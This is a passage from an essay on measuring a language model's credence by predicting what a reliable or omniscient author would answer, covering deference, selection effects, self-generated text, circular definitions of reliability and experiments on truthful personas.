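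P(H | adviser has P′) = P′(H | X)

Here H is the claim, P′ is the adviser's probability function and X is the extra information that the adviser lacks.

The same thing can happen inside a prompt. Suppose the text gives a patient's blood results and then begins a letter written by an excellent physician before the results arrived. The mean of the probabilities in the predicted letter doesn't reflect the results, although the network has them. This problem is solved by including the results in the question the physician answers, because the physician then has all the relevant information and the guru formula reduces to ordinary deference.

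Elga thinks that complete deference is rarely reasonable, even towards good advisers. If a forecaster became confident that it would rain eggplants, it would be sensible to conclude that she had lost her mind. Similarly, if a prompt only partly filters out unreliable authors, an outlandish statement is evidence that an unreliable author wrote it. The model's credence given that statement should then be much lower than the probability in the statement.

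### When the model does not defer

Without deference, the mean can miss the credence. Let g(x) be the model's credence in A given that the author's is x. Total expectation still holds, so

mean of E − C(A) = Σ C(E = x) × (x − g(x))

The difference between the mean predicted statement and the model's probability is the author's average miscalibration, as implied by the model's own probabilities. If x and g(x) never differ by more than 0.05, the mean is within 0.05 of the model's probability. Briggs (2009) similarly concludes that an agent who is nearly certain she will update properly should come close to deferring to her later self.

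Suppose the author who sees a sign that is right 90% of the time forgets that A was already fairly probable and states "90%" or "10%". The mean statement is 0.66 × 0.9 + 0.34 × 0.1, or about 0.63. Given the statement "90%", the model's credence should be 0.95, and given "10%" it should be 0.21. Averaging these corrected numbers restores 0.7. But the correction uses g(x), which is itself a model credence, the kind of quantity the readout was meant to measure. Researchers could instead estimate the correction from questions with known answers, if the author's errors on them resemble those on the question of interest.

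Agreement between the mean and the credence does not prove that the model defers. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) gives two examples in which an agent finds possibilities a and b equally likely. In the first, an expert always gives the true possibility a credence of 0.2, so the expert's credence in a is 0.2 if a is true and 0.8 if b is true. The mean is 0.5, which matches the agent's credence even though the expert always favors the false possibility. In the second, an expert gives a credence of 0.9 to a if a is true and 0.8 to b if b is true. This expert is always closer to the truth than the agent, but the mean credence in a is 0.55 rather than the agent's 0.5.

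Dorst and colleagues use the second expert to argue that the equation for deference is too strict. They are mainly concerned with modest experts, who are unsure whether their own opinions are the expert ones. An agent who supposes that an expert has certain credences is sure, under that supposition, that the expert has them. A modest expert with those credences is not sure of this, so the agent cannot adopt all of them without contradiction. They propose that deferring to an expert means preferring to base every decision on the expert's probabilities. They prove that this is equivalent to requiring that one's own estimate of a quantity be at least t, given that the expert's estimate is at least t.

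Real well-informed writers are often modest in this sense, so a model may have good reason to trust them without satisfying the equation. A model that trusts such an author should have a credence of at least 0.9 after learning that the author's is at least 0.9. But this one-sided condition doesn't guarantee that the mean equals the model's credence, as the example of the expert with the mean of 0.55 shows.

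### Reports that exist because they are true

The proof also assumes that supposing a reliable author is answering does not change the probability of A. If R is that supposition, the mean gives C(A | R), which may differ from C(A).

Suppose a model's credence that a certain car has a brake defect is 0.02. A reliable reporter would write about the defect with probability 0.5 if it were real, and with probability 0.01 if it were not, perhaps to dispel a rumour. A researcher heads the prompt with the reporter's name and a title that mentions the defect. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the defect is real becomes

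(0.02 × 0.5) / (0.02 × 0.5 + 0.98 × 0.01) ≈ 0.51

The credence rises from 0.02 to 0.51 before the article states anything. A reader who came across such an article would be right to hold a credence of 0.51. But here the researcher made up the title, so no reporter chose to cover the defect, and the choice of subject is not evidence.

The effect can also go the other way, for example when the reliable author is a fact-checker, because fact-checkers write mostly about false claims. If a fact-checker discusses a false claim with probability 0.1 and a true one with probability 0.02, then supposing that a fact-checker is discussing A lowers a credence of 0.7 in A to about 0.32.

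Selection has no effect if the author would address the claim equally often whether it was true or false. An author who works through a fixed questionnaire nearly meets this condition. The words "when someone asks" in the proposal help too, but people also select their questions, and few ask about a brake defect unless something has made them suspect one.

In *Taking LLMs Seriously (As Language Models)*, Demski suggests a training method, inspired by the expectation-maximisation algorithm, in which the network jointly infers missing author labels and learns its weights. This is meant to stop the model from drawing conclusions from the fact that a document has an author label. It would not address the reporter's choice of subject, which would be informative even if every document had a label.

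### Suppositions that change the facts

Some claims cannot stay true once a reliable author discusses them. For example, a model might reasonably give a credence of 0.9 to the claim that no reliable author has ever written about a certain village festival. If the prompt supposes that a reliable author is writing about the festival, the claim becomes false, so the probability read from an accurate prediction of the author's answer is near 0.

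The philosopher Robert Shope described this type of mistake in 1978 and named it the conditional fallacy. The mistake is to analyse a statement by what would hold under some supposition, when the supposition itself could change whether the statement is true. The constitutive version is an analysis of this form, because it defines a present credence by what a model would predict if a certain author were answering. Shope was writing about analysis in philosophy, so applying the fallacy to a readout is another extrapolation.

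Selection is only part of the problem. A questionnaire would remove the evidence in the reporter's choice of subject, but an author who answers a question about the festival is still writing about it. Other versions of the proposal fail on other claims. If we suppose that the author is omniscient, "nobody knows who wrote this pamphlet" becomes false, and if we suppose that someone asks the author, "nobody has ever asked this" becomes false.

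Wording the question more carefully is often enough. For example, the author can be asked whether any reliable author had written about the festival before the present text. If no rewording works, the claim needs a different readout. Most claims about diseases, bridges or chemical reactions are safe because their truth does not depend on who writes about them. The risk is greatest for claims about the text itself, its author, or how much people know.

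### Text that the model has written

The last problem arises when a program samples text from the model and then reads a probability later in the same text. Let A be the claim that a bridge closed last week and B the claim that ferry traffic rose. Suppose A has probability 0.5, and B has probability 0.95 if A is true and 0.1 if A is false. The probability of B is then 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.525.

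The program gives a probability of 0.5 that an omniscient author would say the bridge closed, so it is equally likely to write that the bridge closed or that it didn't. If it writes that the bridge closed, the text then contains an omniscient author's testimony, and the probability of B rises to 0.95. If it writes the opposite, the probability falls to 0.1, though in neither case has anyone learned anything about the bridge.

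Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, call this self-delusion and analyse it with a game. One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the box with the prize. A model learns from records of the expert's choices, which do not state in advance where the prize is, and then chooses for itself. It gives each box a probability of 1/2 and picks one at random. In the records, whichever box the expert opened contained the prize, so the model now predicts with certainty that its own box contains the prize, although the correct probability is still 1/2.

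The error lies in treating a choice that the model generated as if the expert had made it. The expert's choice depends on where the prize is, so it is evidence about the location. The model's choice has no such connection. Ortega and colleagues therefore treat it as an intervention, written do(a), which cuts the link from the location to the choice:

P(location | do(a)) = P(location) = 1/2

The model can still learn from what it finds in the box, because the contents do depend on the location.

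Further evidence does not always correct the mistake. Ortega and colleagues also modeled an expert playing a slot machine with five arms. The best arm pays out with probability 0.75 and the others with probability 0.25. The expert pulls the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. When the imitator treated its own past choices as the expert's, it settled on the wrong arm in two of three twenty-round runs. It was mostly pulling the best arm by the end of all three runs when it treated those choices as interventions.

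Seeing the expert pull an arm is 6 to 1 evidence that this arm is best rather than any given other arm. Seeing the arm fail to pay out is only 3 to 1 evidence the other way. An imitator that mistakes its own pull for the expert's therefore becomes more confident in an arm even after losing on it.

Ortega and colleagues apply the same analysis to language models. A text may depend on facts that were available to its human author but not to the model. The human's words should count as evidence about those facts, but words the model generated should not. An ordinary language model treats all the words alike. This makes little difference if the human's words reveal most of the hidden information, but it can make a large difference if they are ambiguous. In the bridge example, treating the drawn sentence as an intervention would leave B at 0.525.

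Leo Gao's post *behavior cloning is miscalibrated* describes a problem with behaviour cloning, which means training a system to imitate recorded demonstrations. Gao regards prompting a language model to act as an agent as a form of it. A person who already knows something has no need to ask about it, so a model that imitates this person will not ask either, even if it lacks the knowledge. It will in effect guess the missing facts and write as confidently as if it had observed them. A reader cannot tell from the text which facts were guessed.

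An omniscient author is the extreme case of a demonstrator who knows more than the model. Such an author never writes "perhaps" or "I don't know", so a model that simulates one perfectly never does either, however uncertain it is. The model's uncertainty would appear only in the probabilities it assigns, or in disagreement between separate runs. Gao notes that the opposite mismatch also occurs, where a model that knows more than the person it imitates gathers information it doesn't need and then discards it to reach the person's less informed decision.

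Averaging over many runs partly corrects the error. Half the runs put the probability of increased ferry traffic at 0.95 and half at 0.1, so the mean is 0.525. But averaging does not help when the question is whether the answer just given was correct. An omniscient author is always correct, so every run gives a probability of 1, even though the program's statement about the bridge is true in only half of them. The prediction about the prize has the same fault. Researchers should therefore not ask a simulated expert to assess an answer that the program sampled from the model and attributed to that expert.

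Changing the training could address the cause. Ortega and colleagues describe a method in which the model makes its own choice, an expert reveals what the right choice would have been at that point, and training penalises the model for giving the expert's choice a low probability. This needs an expert who can respond to the model's choices. Recorded demonstrations alone are not enough, because they don't show what the expert would have done after a different choice. A base model has this limitation because it learns from recorded text. Gao points out that reinforcement learning encourages calibration, since overconfidence lowers the reward, but a badly designed reward can introduce new faults.

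A heading that a researcher invents is also an action rather than an observation. Ortega and colleagues make this point about planning methods that condition on a desired goal. Someone chose the goal, so it is not evidence about the hidden facts. By the same reasoning, a model that treated the title about the brake defect as an intervention would keep its credence at 0.02. It would still be wrong about the village festival, because an intervention removes only the links from earlier causes. The effects of the supposed article remain, including that a reliable author has now written about the festival.

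However, generated text can improve a model's credence. If a model writes out the intermediate steps of a long multiplication, its credence about the product is better informed afterwards. Smolin and Wilder's finding that credences change during reasoning may partly reflect this. Ruling out all generated text would discard such improvements along with the delusions.

### Which quantity to read

For a settled fact that the chosen author would certainly know, the probability of "yes" divided by the total probability of "yes" and "no" is enough to give the model's credence. Researchers should measure it directly after the question, before sampling any of the answer. If the author makes mistakes that the model cannot foresee, but at known rates, the inversion formula corrects for them.

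For forecasts, open scientific questions and other questions on which a well-informed person might be unsure, the mean stated probability is the better choice. The question should include all the relevant evidence from the prompt, and its wording should not suggest that the author chose the subject because of the answer. Researchers can compute the mean from the model's probabilities for the possible numbers, or estimate it by drawing many answers. For the doctor's 90% and 30%, a hundred independent draws estimate the mean with a standard error of about 0.03, compared with about 0.05 for a hundred yes-or-no answers from an omniscient author. Demski would also train models to give conditional probabilities and other statistics directly when asked, which would make the draws unnecessary if the training worked.

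If reasoning is likely to help, the model should reason separately in each run and end with a probability, and researchers should average the probabilities. The context for one run must not include answers from other runs, since the model would treat them as testimony.

Recording how much the numbers vary is also useful. A model might predict that an author would always say "70%", or that the author would say "100%" seven times in ten and "0%" otherwise. The mean, and so the model's credence, is 0.7 in both cases. But the first prediction implies that a real expert like this author would add nothing to what the model knows, while the second implies that the expert could settle the question.

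## Specifying "reliable" without circularity

To read a credence from a simulated author, a researcher first has to choose the author. They can do this with a heading, a journal name, sample answers or a setting inside the network, but whichever they use has to separate reliable authors from the rest. A description of "reliable" can be circular in two ways, and one that avoids the first may still be circular in the second.

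### Two circles

The definitional circle arises if "reliable" means "says what the model believes". The proposal then becomes:

credence in A = P(author affirms A | author says what the model believes)

If a reliable author is defined as one who shares the model's credence, the author will express that credence whatever it is, so the equation gives no way to find it.

Defining a reliable author as one the model defers to is circular. The definition is easy to adopt by accident, because the mean of an author's stated probabilities equals the model's credence if the model defers to that author. But to test for deference, a researcher has to know the model's credence in A on the supposition that the author's credence is x, which already requires a way to read the model's credences.

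If the readout uses the predicted answers of the author being tested, every author passes. Suppose a text states that an astrologer gives a probability of 0.9 to the claim that people born under Scorpio are secretive. A model that predicts this astrologer's answer will give a mean of 0.9, so it will appear to defer to the astrologer completely. A psychologist would pass too. If the researcher instead uses the psychologist's predicted answers to test the astrologer, the astrologer will probably fail, but only because the researcher had already decided to trust the psychologist.

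Smolin and Wilder inferred credences from models' bets and choices as well as from their stated probabilities. A researcher could avoid the circularity by using credences inferred from decisions alone to find out whom a model defers to. The simulated author would then be an easier way to estimate those credences and would play no part in defining them.

The evidential circle arises even when the definition is sound. If "reliable" means "usually right", the definition does not mention the model's beliefs. But finding out which authors are usually right requires knowing which claims are true, and someone who already knew this about the claims in question would not need the author. The philosopher Garrett Cullity discusses a similar problem in ethics. If I am justified in trusting a moral judgement of mine because I am justified in believing that I am a good moral judge, I need a reason for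 that belief. This belief is itself a moral judgement, so the demand for reasons seems to start again.

This circularity is more or less serious depending on who chooses the reliable authors. A researcher who picks a journal relies on their own beliefs about journals. A model that picks out the reliable authors relies on its own information about what is true, which is fine if the aim is to find out what the model believes. The danger is that the model may sort authors by something other than accuracy.

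### Seven specifications

| Specification | Who fixes the standard | What the model may latch onto | Circle that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| A label, such as "an expert" | Writers who used the word in the training text | Credentials, confidence, formal prose | Evidential: someone must know that people with this label are right |
| A named source | The researcher who picks it, and its editors | House style and past statements | Evidential: the choice depends on beliefs about its accuracy |
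| Correct answers in the prompt | Whoever wrote the answer key | Conformity, or a habit such as answering "no" | Evidential, for questions outside the key |
| A bare definition: "someone who says only what is true" | The world, as the model estimates it | People who claim to speak only the truth | None, if the network applies the definition |
| The model's own trust in sources | The model | Fame or frequency in the training text | Definitional, unless decisions reveal the trust |
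| An internal feature | Whoever labelled the examples that reveal it | Anything that accompanies the labels | Evidential, in the labels |
| Training on verified answers | The people who verify them | Whatever persuades those people | Evidential, where nobody can verify |

A label such as "an expert" gets its meaning from how people use it, and they apply it to surgeons, wine tasters and astrologers. *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) proposes that a model groups truthful authors by features their texts share, such as formality or agreement about certain facts. If so, the label "an expert" might mainly favour formal writers.

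Naming a source, such as a journal, is more definite. It also fixes a date, because the network can imitate the journal only as it was in the training text. If the journal never covered a subject, the network has to extrapolate from the journal's general outlook and style.

A record of correct answers can quickly rule out some kinds of author, but it can't distinguish between kinds that are equally accurate on those questions. Suppose a prompt contains twenty correct answers to textbook questions, and three kinds of author might have written them. Guessers are right half the time. Investigators, who weigh the evidence themselves, are right 95% of the time, and so are conformists, who repeat what their profession teaches. If each author's answers are independent of one another, the record favours investigators over guessers by (0.95 / 0.5)²⁰, or about 376,000 to 1. It favours conformists over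 guessers by the same amount, so neither this record nor a longer one of the same kind provides evidence about whether an investigator or a conformist is writing.

A record of correct answers may also reflect a mere habit. Joshi and colleagues note that many questions in TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, contain a false assumption, so "no" is often the correct answer. A model could continue such a record well by imitating someone who denies everything.

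The bare definition describes the omniscient author, whose predicted answer equals the credence of a coherent model. It avoids both circles, because "true" does not mean "what the model believes" and the researcher does not have to know which claims are true. But the network receives the definition as text, so it may respond to the kind of people who write such things instead of to the meaning, just as it may with a heading that calls its author highly reliable.

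A researcher could also rank sources by how much the model trusts them, by giving it contradictory reports from many pairs of sources and observing which report its decisions follow. But this trust is itself a set of conditional credences, so defining credence in terms of it is circular. The ranking can still help someone who only wants to measure credences and is willing to infer the trust from decisions.

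Researchers can look for an internal feature, a pattern of activity that separates truthful speakers from others, and then set it to a high value. The feature they find depends on how they label their examples. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments show only that some features let a model group truthful authors, and that these features may be spurious. Burns and colleagues avoided labels by searching for a feature that gives a statement and its negation opposite values. But any consistent author's opinions have this property, including a consistent astrologer's.

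Training on verified answers, as in Demski's plan, changes the model as well as the choice of author. Any credence researchers read afterwards belongs to the trained model, which may differ from the original. Demski also suggests that different users might choose different standards of truth, in which case the developers would not be the only people deciding what "reliable" means.

### An expert astrologer and a mistaken profession

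Joshi and colleagues define truthful text as text consistent with the facts that most experts in a field accept. This definition is practical, because researchers can look up what experts accept, and it avoids circularity. But if "reliable" means "truthful" in this sense, the probability that a reliable author affirms A is a forecast of whether most experts accept A. It is a credence about A only to the extent that the model predicts that the majority is right.

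The definition also requires someone to choose the field. Astrologers have the most training on whether Mars in the seventh house makes for a quarrelsome marriage, and most of them would say yes. A researcher can avoid this answer by assigning the question to psychology or statistics, but that requires already having a view about which fields produce knowledge, so the definition is still evidentially circular, now in the choice of field rather than the choice of authors.

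An astrologer can have an excellent track record if the record is made up of calculations of the planets' positions, which a good astrologer gets right. That record is no evidence that the astrologer's predictions about marriages are reliable.

In 1980, nearly all specialists wrongly attributed stomach ulcers to stress and excess acid. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren later showed that a bacterium causes most of them. If a model had learned only from text written before 1980, the label "an expert", the name of a leading textbook and a record of correct answers about the stomach would all lead it to predict the mistake. Under the definition used by Joshi and colleagues, the prediction would even be truthful, and the same sentence would have become untruthful some years later although nothing about ulcers had changed.

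The bare definition might do better, because the older literature contains scattered reports of bacteria in the stomach, but only if the network combined those reports into an estimate of its own. If the network's credence in the bacterial explanation just matches the profession's, that credence is low, and a low readout measures it correctly even though the explanation is true.

### Copernicus in Latin

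A harder case is a model trained only on sixteenth-century Latin text and asked whether the Earth moves around the sun. Copernicus published his argument that it does in 1543, so the text contains the true answer, but most learned authors rejected it. The model answers "no" when conditioned on learned men, Aristotle or the church's scholars.

Correct answers in the prompt do little to change this. Copernicus's system and the older Earth-centred one predicted the positions of the planets about equally well, so a list of successful predictions is about equally likely to come from followers of either. Verified answers would not help either, because nobody at the time could check whether the Earth moved. A moving Earth should make the nearer stars appear to shift slightly over the year, but astronomers first measured this shift in 1838.

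A confident "yes" would also have been a poor answer in 1550, since the missing shift counted against Copernicus. A good readout would return the credence the model gives his theory after weighing such arguments. A readout of 0.02 would be poor if it reflected only how few Copernicans there were, even though a careful reasoner might also have arrived at a low number.

If researchers removed Copernicus and his followers from the training text, the task would be harder still. Joshi and colleagues infer that, if their hypothesis is right, a model cannot extend truthfulness to contexts where the training data contain no truthful statements. Grouping authors helps a model choose among answers that somebody gave, but the model would have to reason from the evidence to reach a new one.

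### When experts divide

On a contested question, different specifications of "reliable" can give quite different numbers even if the model has perfect information about the experts. Suppose 60% of the experts assign a claim a probability of 0.7 and the other 40% assign it 0.2.

Suppose 60% of experts give a claim a probability of 0.7 and the other 40% give it 0.2. If each expert has to answer "yes" or "no", a randomly chosen one says "yes" with probability 0.6. An author who always affirms what most experts accept says "yes" with probability 1. The experts' mean stated probability is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.5. A named journal might report the disagreement without taking a side, in which case there would be no "yes" or "no" from which to calculate an assent ratio.

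The model's own credence could differ from all of these. If it gives the minority more weight, perhaps because they ran better experiments, its credence might be 0.3. The mean of 0.5 would equal its credence only if the model deferred to an expert drawn at random. To recover 0.3, the specification has to either weight the experts as the model does or describe an author who knows which side is right.

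### Firth's ideal observer

Moral philosophers have faced a similar problem in describing an ideal judge. In 1952, Roderick Firth proposed that a moral statement about an act means that any ideal observer would react to the act in a certain way. Firth's observer knows every fact except the ethical ones. An observer defined as knowing the ethical facts could not be used to explain what those facts are.

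A researcher could describe a reliable author in the same way, by what the author has seen, leaving out the answer. If the question is what causes ulcers, the author might be someone who has read every laboratory report and patient record but has not been told the cause. The researcher can write this description without knowing the cause, and the model does not need to have read the reports. It can average over what they might contain, and if it expects the author to reason from them as it would, the mean of the probabilities it predicts the author would give is its own credence.

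The exception is harder to define for ordinary facts than for ethical ones. A record of an ulcer that healed when antibiotics killed the bacteria comes close to stating the cause, so the line between evidence and answer is unclear. The author also has to reason well, which needs its own standard. Firth's definition refers to "any" ideal observer, so it gives no verdict if two of them could react differently. Two careful authors with the same records might likewise assign credences of 0.7 and 0.2 to the same claim.

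### Does best opinion determine the facts?

On Firth's theory, the observer's reaction is what makes an act right. One could instead hold that the observer approves because the act is right and the observer has excellent judgement. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Primary and Secondary Qualities* traces this contrast to Plato's *Euthyphro*, in which Socrates and Euthyphro agree that the gods love all and only pious acts but disagree about which fact explains the other. The two versions of the proposal differ in the same way. On the constitutive version, a model has a credence of 0.8 because it gives a probability of 0.8 to a reliable author's "yes", whereas on the measuring version it gives that probability because its credence is 0.8.

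The philosopher Crispin Wright devised a test for such disagreements. It starts from an equation of this form:

If conditions C hold, then x is F if and only if a suitable judge judges that x is F.

For the colour red, C includes good light and an attentive observer with normal eyesight. Best opinion determines which things are F, rather than merely tracking them, if the equation meets four requirements:

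- Anyone who has the concept can know that the equation is true by reflection, without further evidence (a priori).
- The conditions are substantial, so they do not amount to "whatever it takes to judge correctly".
- The conditions do not presuppose any facts about which things are F.
- Nothing explains why the equation meets the other requirements better than the idea that the judgements determine the facts.

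According to Wright, red passes the test, but shape and moral qualities fail. Shape fails because measuring an object's sides and angles takes priority over looking at it, and only experience shows that looks and measurements agree. Moral qualities fail because the judge has to be "morally suitable", which already presupposes facts about right and wrong. The word "reliable" can bring the same kind of presupposition into the proposal.

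Applied to credence, the equation becomes: if a reliable author answers the question, the model's credence in A is x if and only if the model gives probability x to "yes". Only the constitutive version needs to pass the test for circularity, and it fails in a different way for each kind of author. The measuring version is exempt because it claims only that the prediction tracks the credence, and experiments can establish how well it does.

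Defining a reliable author as one to whom the model defers is circular, because the definition presupposes the model's credences. Naming a particular encyclopedia as the author avoids the circularity, but then nobody can know by reflection alone that the model's credence matches what it predicts the encyclopedia would say. Bets and decisions are also evidence about credence, much as measurements are evidence about shape, so any match has to be discovered. A theorist could stipulate that "credence" means the answer the model predicts the encyclopedia would give. The two would then match by definition, but the stipulated number might have little to do with what guides the model's decisions.

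An omniscient author comes closer to passing. If a model's probabilities are coherent, one can prove that its probability of "yes" equals its credence in A. But coherence is a relation between the credence in A and the model's other probabilities, so requiring coherence presupposes that the model already has a credence in A. The proof also explains the match without assuming that the prediction constitutes the credence. Wright excludes pain for a similar reason. People who judge that they are in pain are right because they are directly aware of the pain, not because their judgment creates it.

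Wright's treatment of intention suggests a weaker constitutive version. People are usually right about what they intend unless they deceive themselves, but "not self-deceived" comes close to meaning "whatever it takes to be right". Wright therefore drops the condition and presumes that people are not deceiving themselves until there is evidence that they are. A defender of the proposal could likewise let the readout settle the model's credence unless the model's decisions conflict with it. However, Wright's presumption concerns people's statements about their own minds, and a model predicting an expert's answer is not making a statement about itself. The defender must also explain which author's answer deserves the presumption, since several reasonable choices of author give different numbers.

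Another problem arises when the conditions for judging a property change that property. Suppose a chameleon on a green carpet is red in the dark but turns green when someone switches on the light to judge its colour. Wright handles such cases by putting the conditions at the start of the equation, so that it applies only once the light is on and doesn't specify the chameleon's colour in the dark. Similarly, a heading that introduces a reliable author may change the model's state, and a constitutive equation with the heading as its condition would not specify the model's credence when the heading is absent.

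Wright's 1987 lecture *Realism, Antirealism, Irrealism, Quasi-Realism* also distinguishes two readings of "normal" in the claim that something is red if and only if normal observers would see it as red in normal circumstances. If "normal" is a statistical term, the way most people respond makes things red. If a normal observer is one whose capacity to detect red is unimpaired, the responses only reflect which things are red. "Reliable" has the same two readings. A researcher can apply a statistical criterion, such as holding a medical degree, without knowing the truth about ulcers, but an author who meets it may still be wrong. If "reliable" means having an unimpaired capacity to detect the truth, the author is guaranteed to be right, but someone has to know who has that capacity to apply the criterion.

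### A credence made of other credences

*Wright on response-dependence and self-knowledge* (2004), a lecture handout, sets out two objections to Wright that also bear on the constitutive version. One is Paul Boghossian's argument that facts about the content of mental states cannot consist in our judgements about them, because a judgement must already have content. The constitutive version similarly explains one probability by another. If the probability of the author's "yes" is itself a credence, it must consist in the probability that a reliable author would affirm that the author will say "yes", and so on without end.

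A defender can stop the regress by treating the probability of "yes" as merely the network's output after a certain text. The text or a setting in the network then has to specify that the author is reliable, rather than this being something the model believes. This makes the exact wording of the heading part of the definition of credence, so swapping in a synonym would change the credence if it changed the output.

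Mark Johnston's objection concerns explanation. It seems informative to say that a model predicts "yes" because it has a high credence in A. But if having a high credence is the same thing as predicting "yes", the explanation reduces to the claim that the model predicts "yes" because it predicts "yes". A defender might deny the objection's assumption that claims that are equivalent a priori can replace each other in an explanation.

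### Ranking sources on questions that people can check

These arguments do not refute the measuring version, but the evidential circle is still a problem for it. The best reply is that people deal with this problem all the time. Someone with no medical training can choose a good doctor by noticing whose diagnoses later tests confirm, and can then trust that doctor about an illness that no test has yet settled. A researcher can likewise score authors on questions with known answers, choose the best, and rely on them for questions whose answers are unknown. This procedure does not assume its own conclusion, because the known claims are different from the ones the researcher wants to learn about. Cullity argues that the regress about moral judgement can also be answered.

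The ranking needs some true claims to start from. Donald Davidson's 1977 thought experiment about an omniscient interpreter gives a reason to think there are plenty. The interpreter knows everything about the world and about what causes a speaker to assent to sentences. Like any interpreter, it works out what the speaker means partly by assuming that the speaker is mostly right. Since the interpreter's beliefs are all true, a speaker who mostly agrees with it must hold mostly true beliefs. If this is correct, the ranking can reasonably start from claims that are widely agreed on in ordinary text, even without an answer key.

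Richard Foley and Richard Fumerton objected that Davidson's argument shows at most what would be true of speakers if such an interpreter existed. Even if Davidson was right that people's beliefs are mostly true, a huge number of those beliefs are dull, such as that snow is cold and that shops close at night, and a profession could still be wrong about ulcers.

Extending the ranking also assumes that the known questions separate the authors who will differ on the unknown ones. Twenty textbook questions did not separate investigators from conformists. Suppose instead that the questions cover five mistakes that a profession later corrected, and that the authors answered before the correction. If an investigator had a 0.6 chance of being right about each and a conformist only 0.05, five correct answers would favour the investigator by 12⁵, or about 249,000 to 1. The answers have to predate the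 correction because conformists also give the right answer after it. The record should include ordinary questions too, since someone who rejects everything the profession teaches would do very well on the five mistakes alone.

Another assumption is that accuracy carries over from one subject to another. In a small artificial world, Joshi and colleagues found that a network consistently extended an agent's accuracy to a new type of problem only when some of the agents in its training data were accurate on every type. The causes of accuracy also have to carry over. Weather forecasters make good predictions partly because they can check them against the weather every day. Someone who writes about the origin of consciousness has no such check, so a good record in forecasting is weak evidence that a forecaster's views on consciousness are accurate.

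Finally, the network has to extend the ranking to unsettled questions in the same way as the researcher. A researcher may have good reason to infer from an author's record that the author would be right about an unsettled question, while the network may model the author only as someone who gives the answers a human checker would accept. Both lead to the same predictions wherever the checker is right, so success on the known questions cannot show which way the network has extended the ranking.

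## Evidence that models learn which authors are reliable

Premise 1 holds that a model separates authors by reliability, and not just by something that accompanies it, such as formal prose or agreement with other authors. Comparing accurate and inaccurate authors who write alike would help show what the model tracks. So would comparing the truth with a false but consistent set of claims that is just as common in the training text.

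| What the network tracks | Accurate and inaccurate authors who write alike | Truth against an equally common, consistent falsehood |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Tells them apart | Favours the truth |
| Style or topic | Does not tell them apart | Favours neither |
| Agreement with other text | Tells them apart | Favours neither |

A model's preference for formal text does not settle whether it has learned which authors are reliable, because a model, like a person, can use formality as evidence of accuracy.

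### Truthful answers to unrelated questions

In 2023, Joshi and colleagues tested their idea of a truthful persona on Alpaca, an early model trained to follow instructions. They gave it questions from TruthfulQA and recorded its internal activity before it began to answer. They then used a linear classifier to predict from this activity whether the answer would be truthful. The classifier's best F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was about 65%. The score rose as Alpaca processed more of the question, and the classifier beat random guessing in five of the six largest question categories.

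The classifier saw only the question, so it could not have checked the answer. Joshi and colleagues think it probably picked up the style of the question or a false assumption in it. It might also have detected which questions Alpaca finds hard, which would have nothing to do with authors.

In their other experiment, they trained Alpaca further on 80% of the TruthfulQA questions, with either true or false answers, and tested it on the remaining 164. As controls, they used the same number of questions from TriviaQA and MS MARCO, two sets of ordinary questions, few of which have a popular wrong answer. The table gives the percentage of truthful answers.

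| Further training | TruthfulQA, judged by a model | TruthfulQA, judged by people | Other misconceptions, judged by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0 | 31.7 | 54.2 |
| True answers | 74.4 | 58.0 | 59.4 |
| False answers | 9.8 | 6.7 | 30.7 |
| TriviaQA | 24.4 | 15.2 | 45.3 |
| MS MARCO | 37.8 | 21.3 | 49.2 |

The test questions share no facts with the training questions, and the controls rule out practice at answering as the cause. Training on a fifth of the questions worked as well as training on four fifths, which suggests that training selected a pattern Alpaca already had. That pattern may not be truthfulness, since a habit of answering "no" also does well on TruthfulQA. The last column is a better test because its 83 questions come from a different collection. Training on true answers raised the score on those questions by only 5 points, with a margin of error of about 10 on each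 figure, while training on false answers lowered it by 23. So the evidence that falsehood carries over to new questions is stronger than the evidence that truthfulness does.

### Agents with their own arithmetic

Joshi and colleagues also trained small networks from scratch on equations, which let them control who was accurate about what. Each equation begins with a label for the agent who wrote it and uses an invented operator with two possible meanings. For example, applying an operator to 3 and 2 might give 5 if it means addition or 1 if it means subtraction. The researchers chose one meaning at random as the true one. Truthful agents use the true meaning at least 80% of the time, and untruthful agents use it at most 20% of the time.

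In training, three agents wrote equations with all four operators. Four others used only three, so the network had to extrapolate their behaviour to the fourth. In one version of the data, two of the fully observed agents were truthful on every operator and the third was untruthful on every operator. The network then predicted that an agent who had been truthful on three operators would be truthful on the fourth, and that an untruthful one would remain untruthful. In another version, each fully observed agent was truthful on only two operators, with little overlap between agents. The network then predicted false answers on the fourth operator even from the agent who had been truthful on the other three, apparently because the fully observed agent who most resembled that one was wrong about the fourth.

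A network can treat an author who is reliable on one subject as reliable on a new one if, in its training text, people who are right about one subject tend to be right about others. This is probably only partly true of real text, since a good chemist may be wrong about diet.

However, as in Andreas's encyclopedia, nothing in the training text shows which side is right, so the network learned that certain agents belong together but could not learn that they were the truthful ones.

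The network also seems to compute both the true and the false answer and then output the one that fits the agent, which bears on premise 3. Even for the least truthful of the four partly observed agents, a linear classifier could read the true answer from the network's activity 93% of the time, compared with 48% for the answer to an unrelated operation. For the most truthful agent, another classifier could read the false answer 79% of the time, compared with 24% for the answer to an unrelated operation.

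### Why tracking truth improves prediction

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) removed stylistic cues in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*. Each of their training sequences consists of two subjects, each followed by an attribute, such as "capital of France, Paris, Churchill's nationality, British". A hidden bit determines whether both attributes are correct (with probability ρ) or both are random picks from N possible attributes. Only someone who knows the facts can tell the two kinds of sequence apart.

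Training penalises a network by −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose that N is large and the network has memorised the correct attributes. A network that uses the first pair to infer the hidden bit can predict the last attribute with certainty in true sequences, at no cost. In false sequences it spreads its probability evenly, at a cost of log N. Its average loss is

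L(tracking) = (1 − ρ) log N

A network that ignores the bit has to hedge. It gives the correct attribute a probability of about ρ and each of the others (1 − ρ)/N, so its average loss is

L(ignoring) = −ρ log ρ − (1 − ρ) log(1 − ρ) + (1 − ρ) log N

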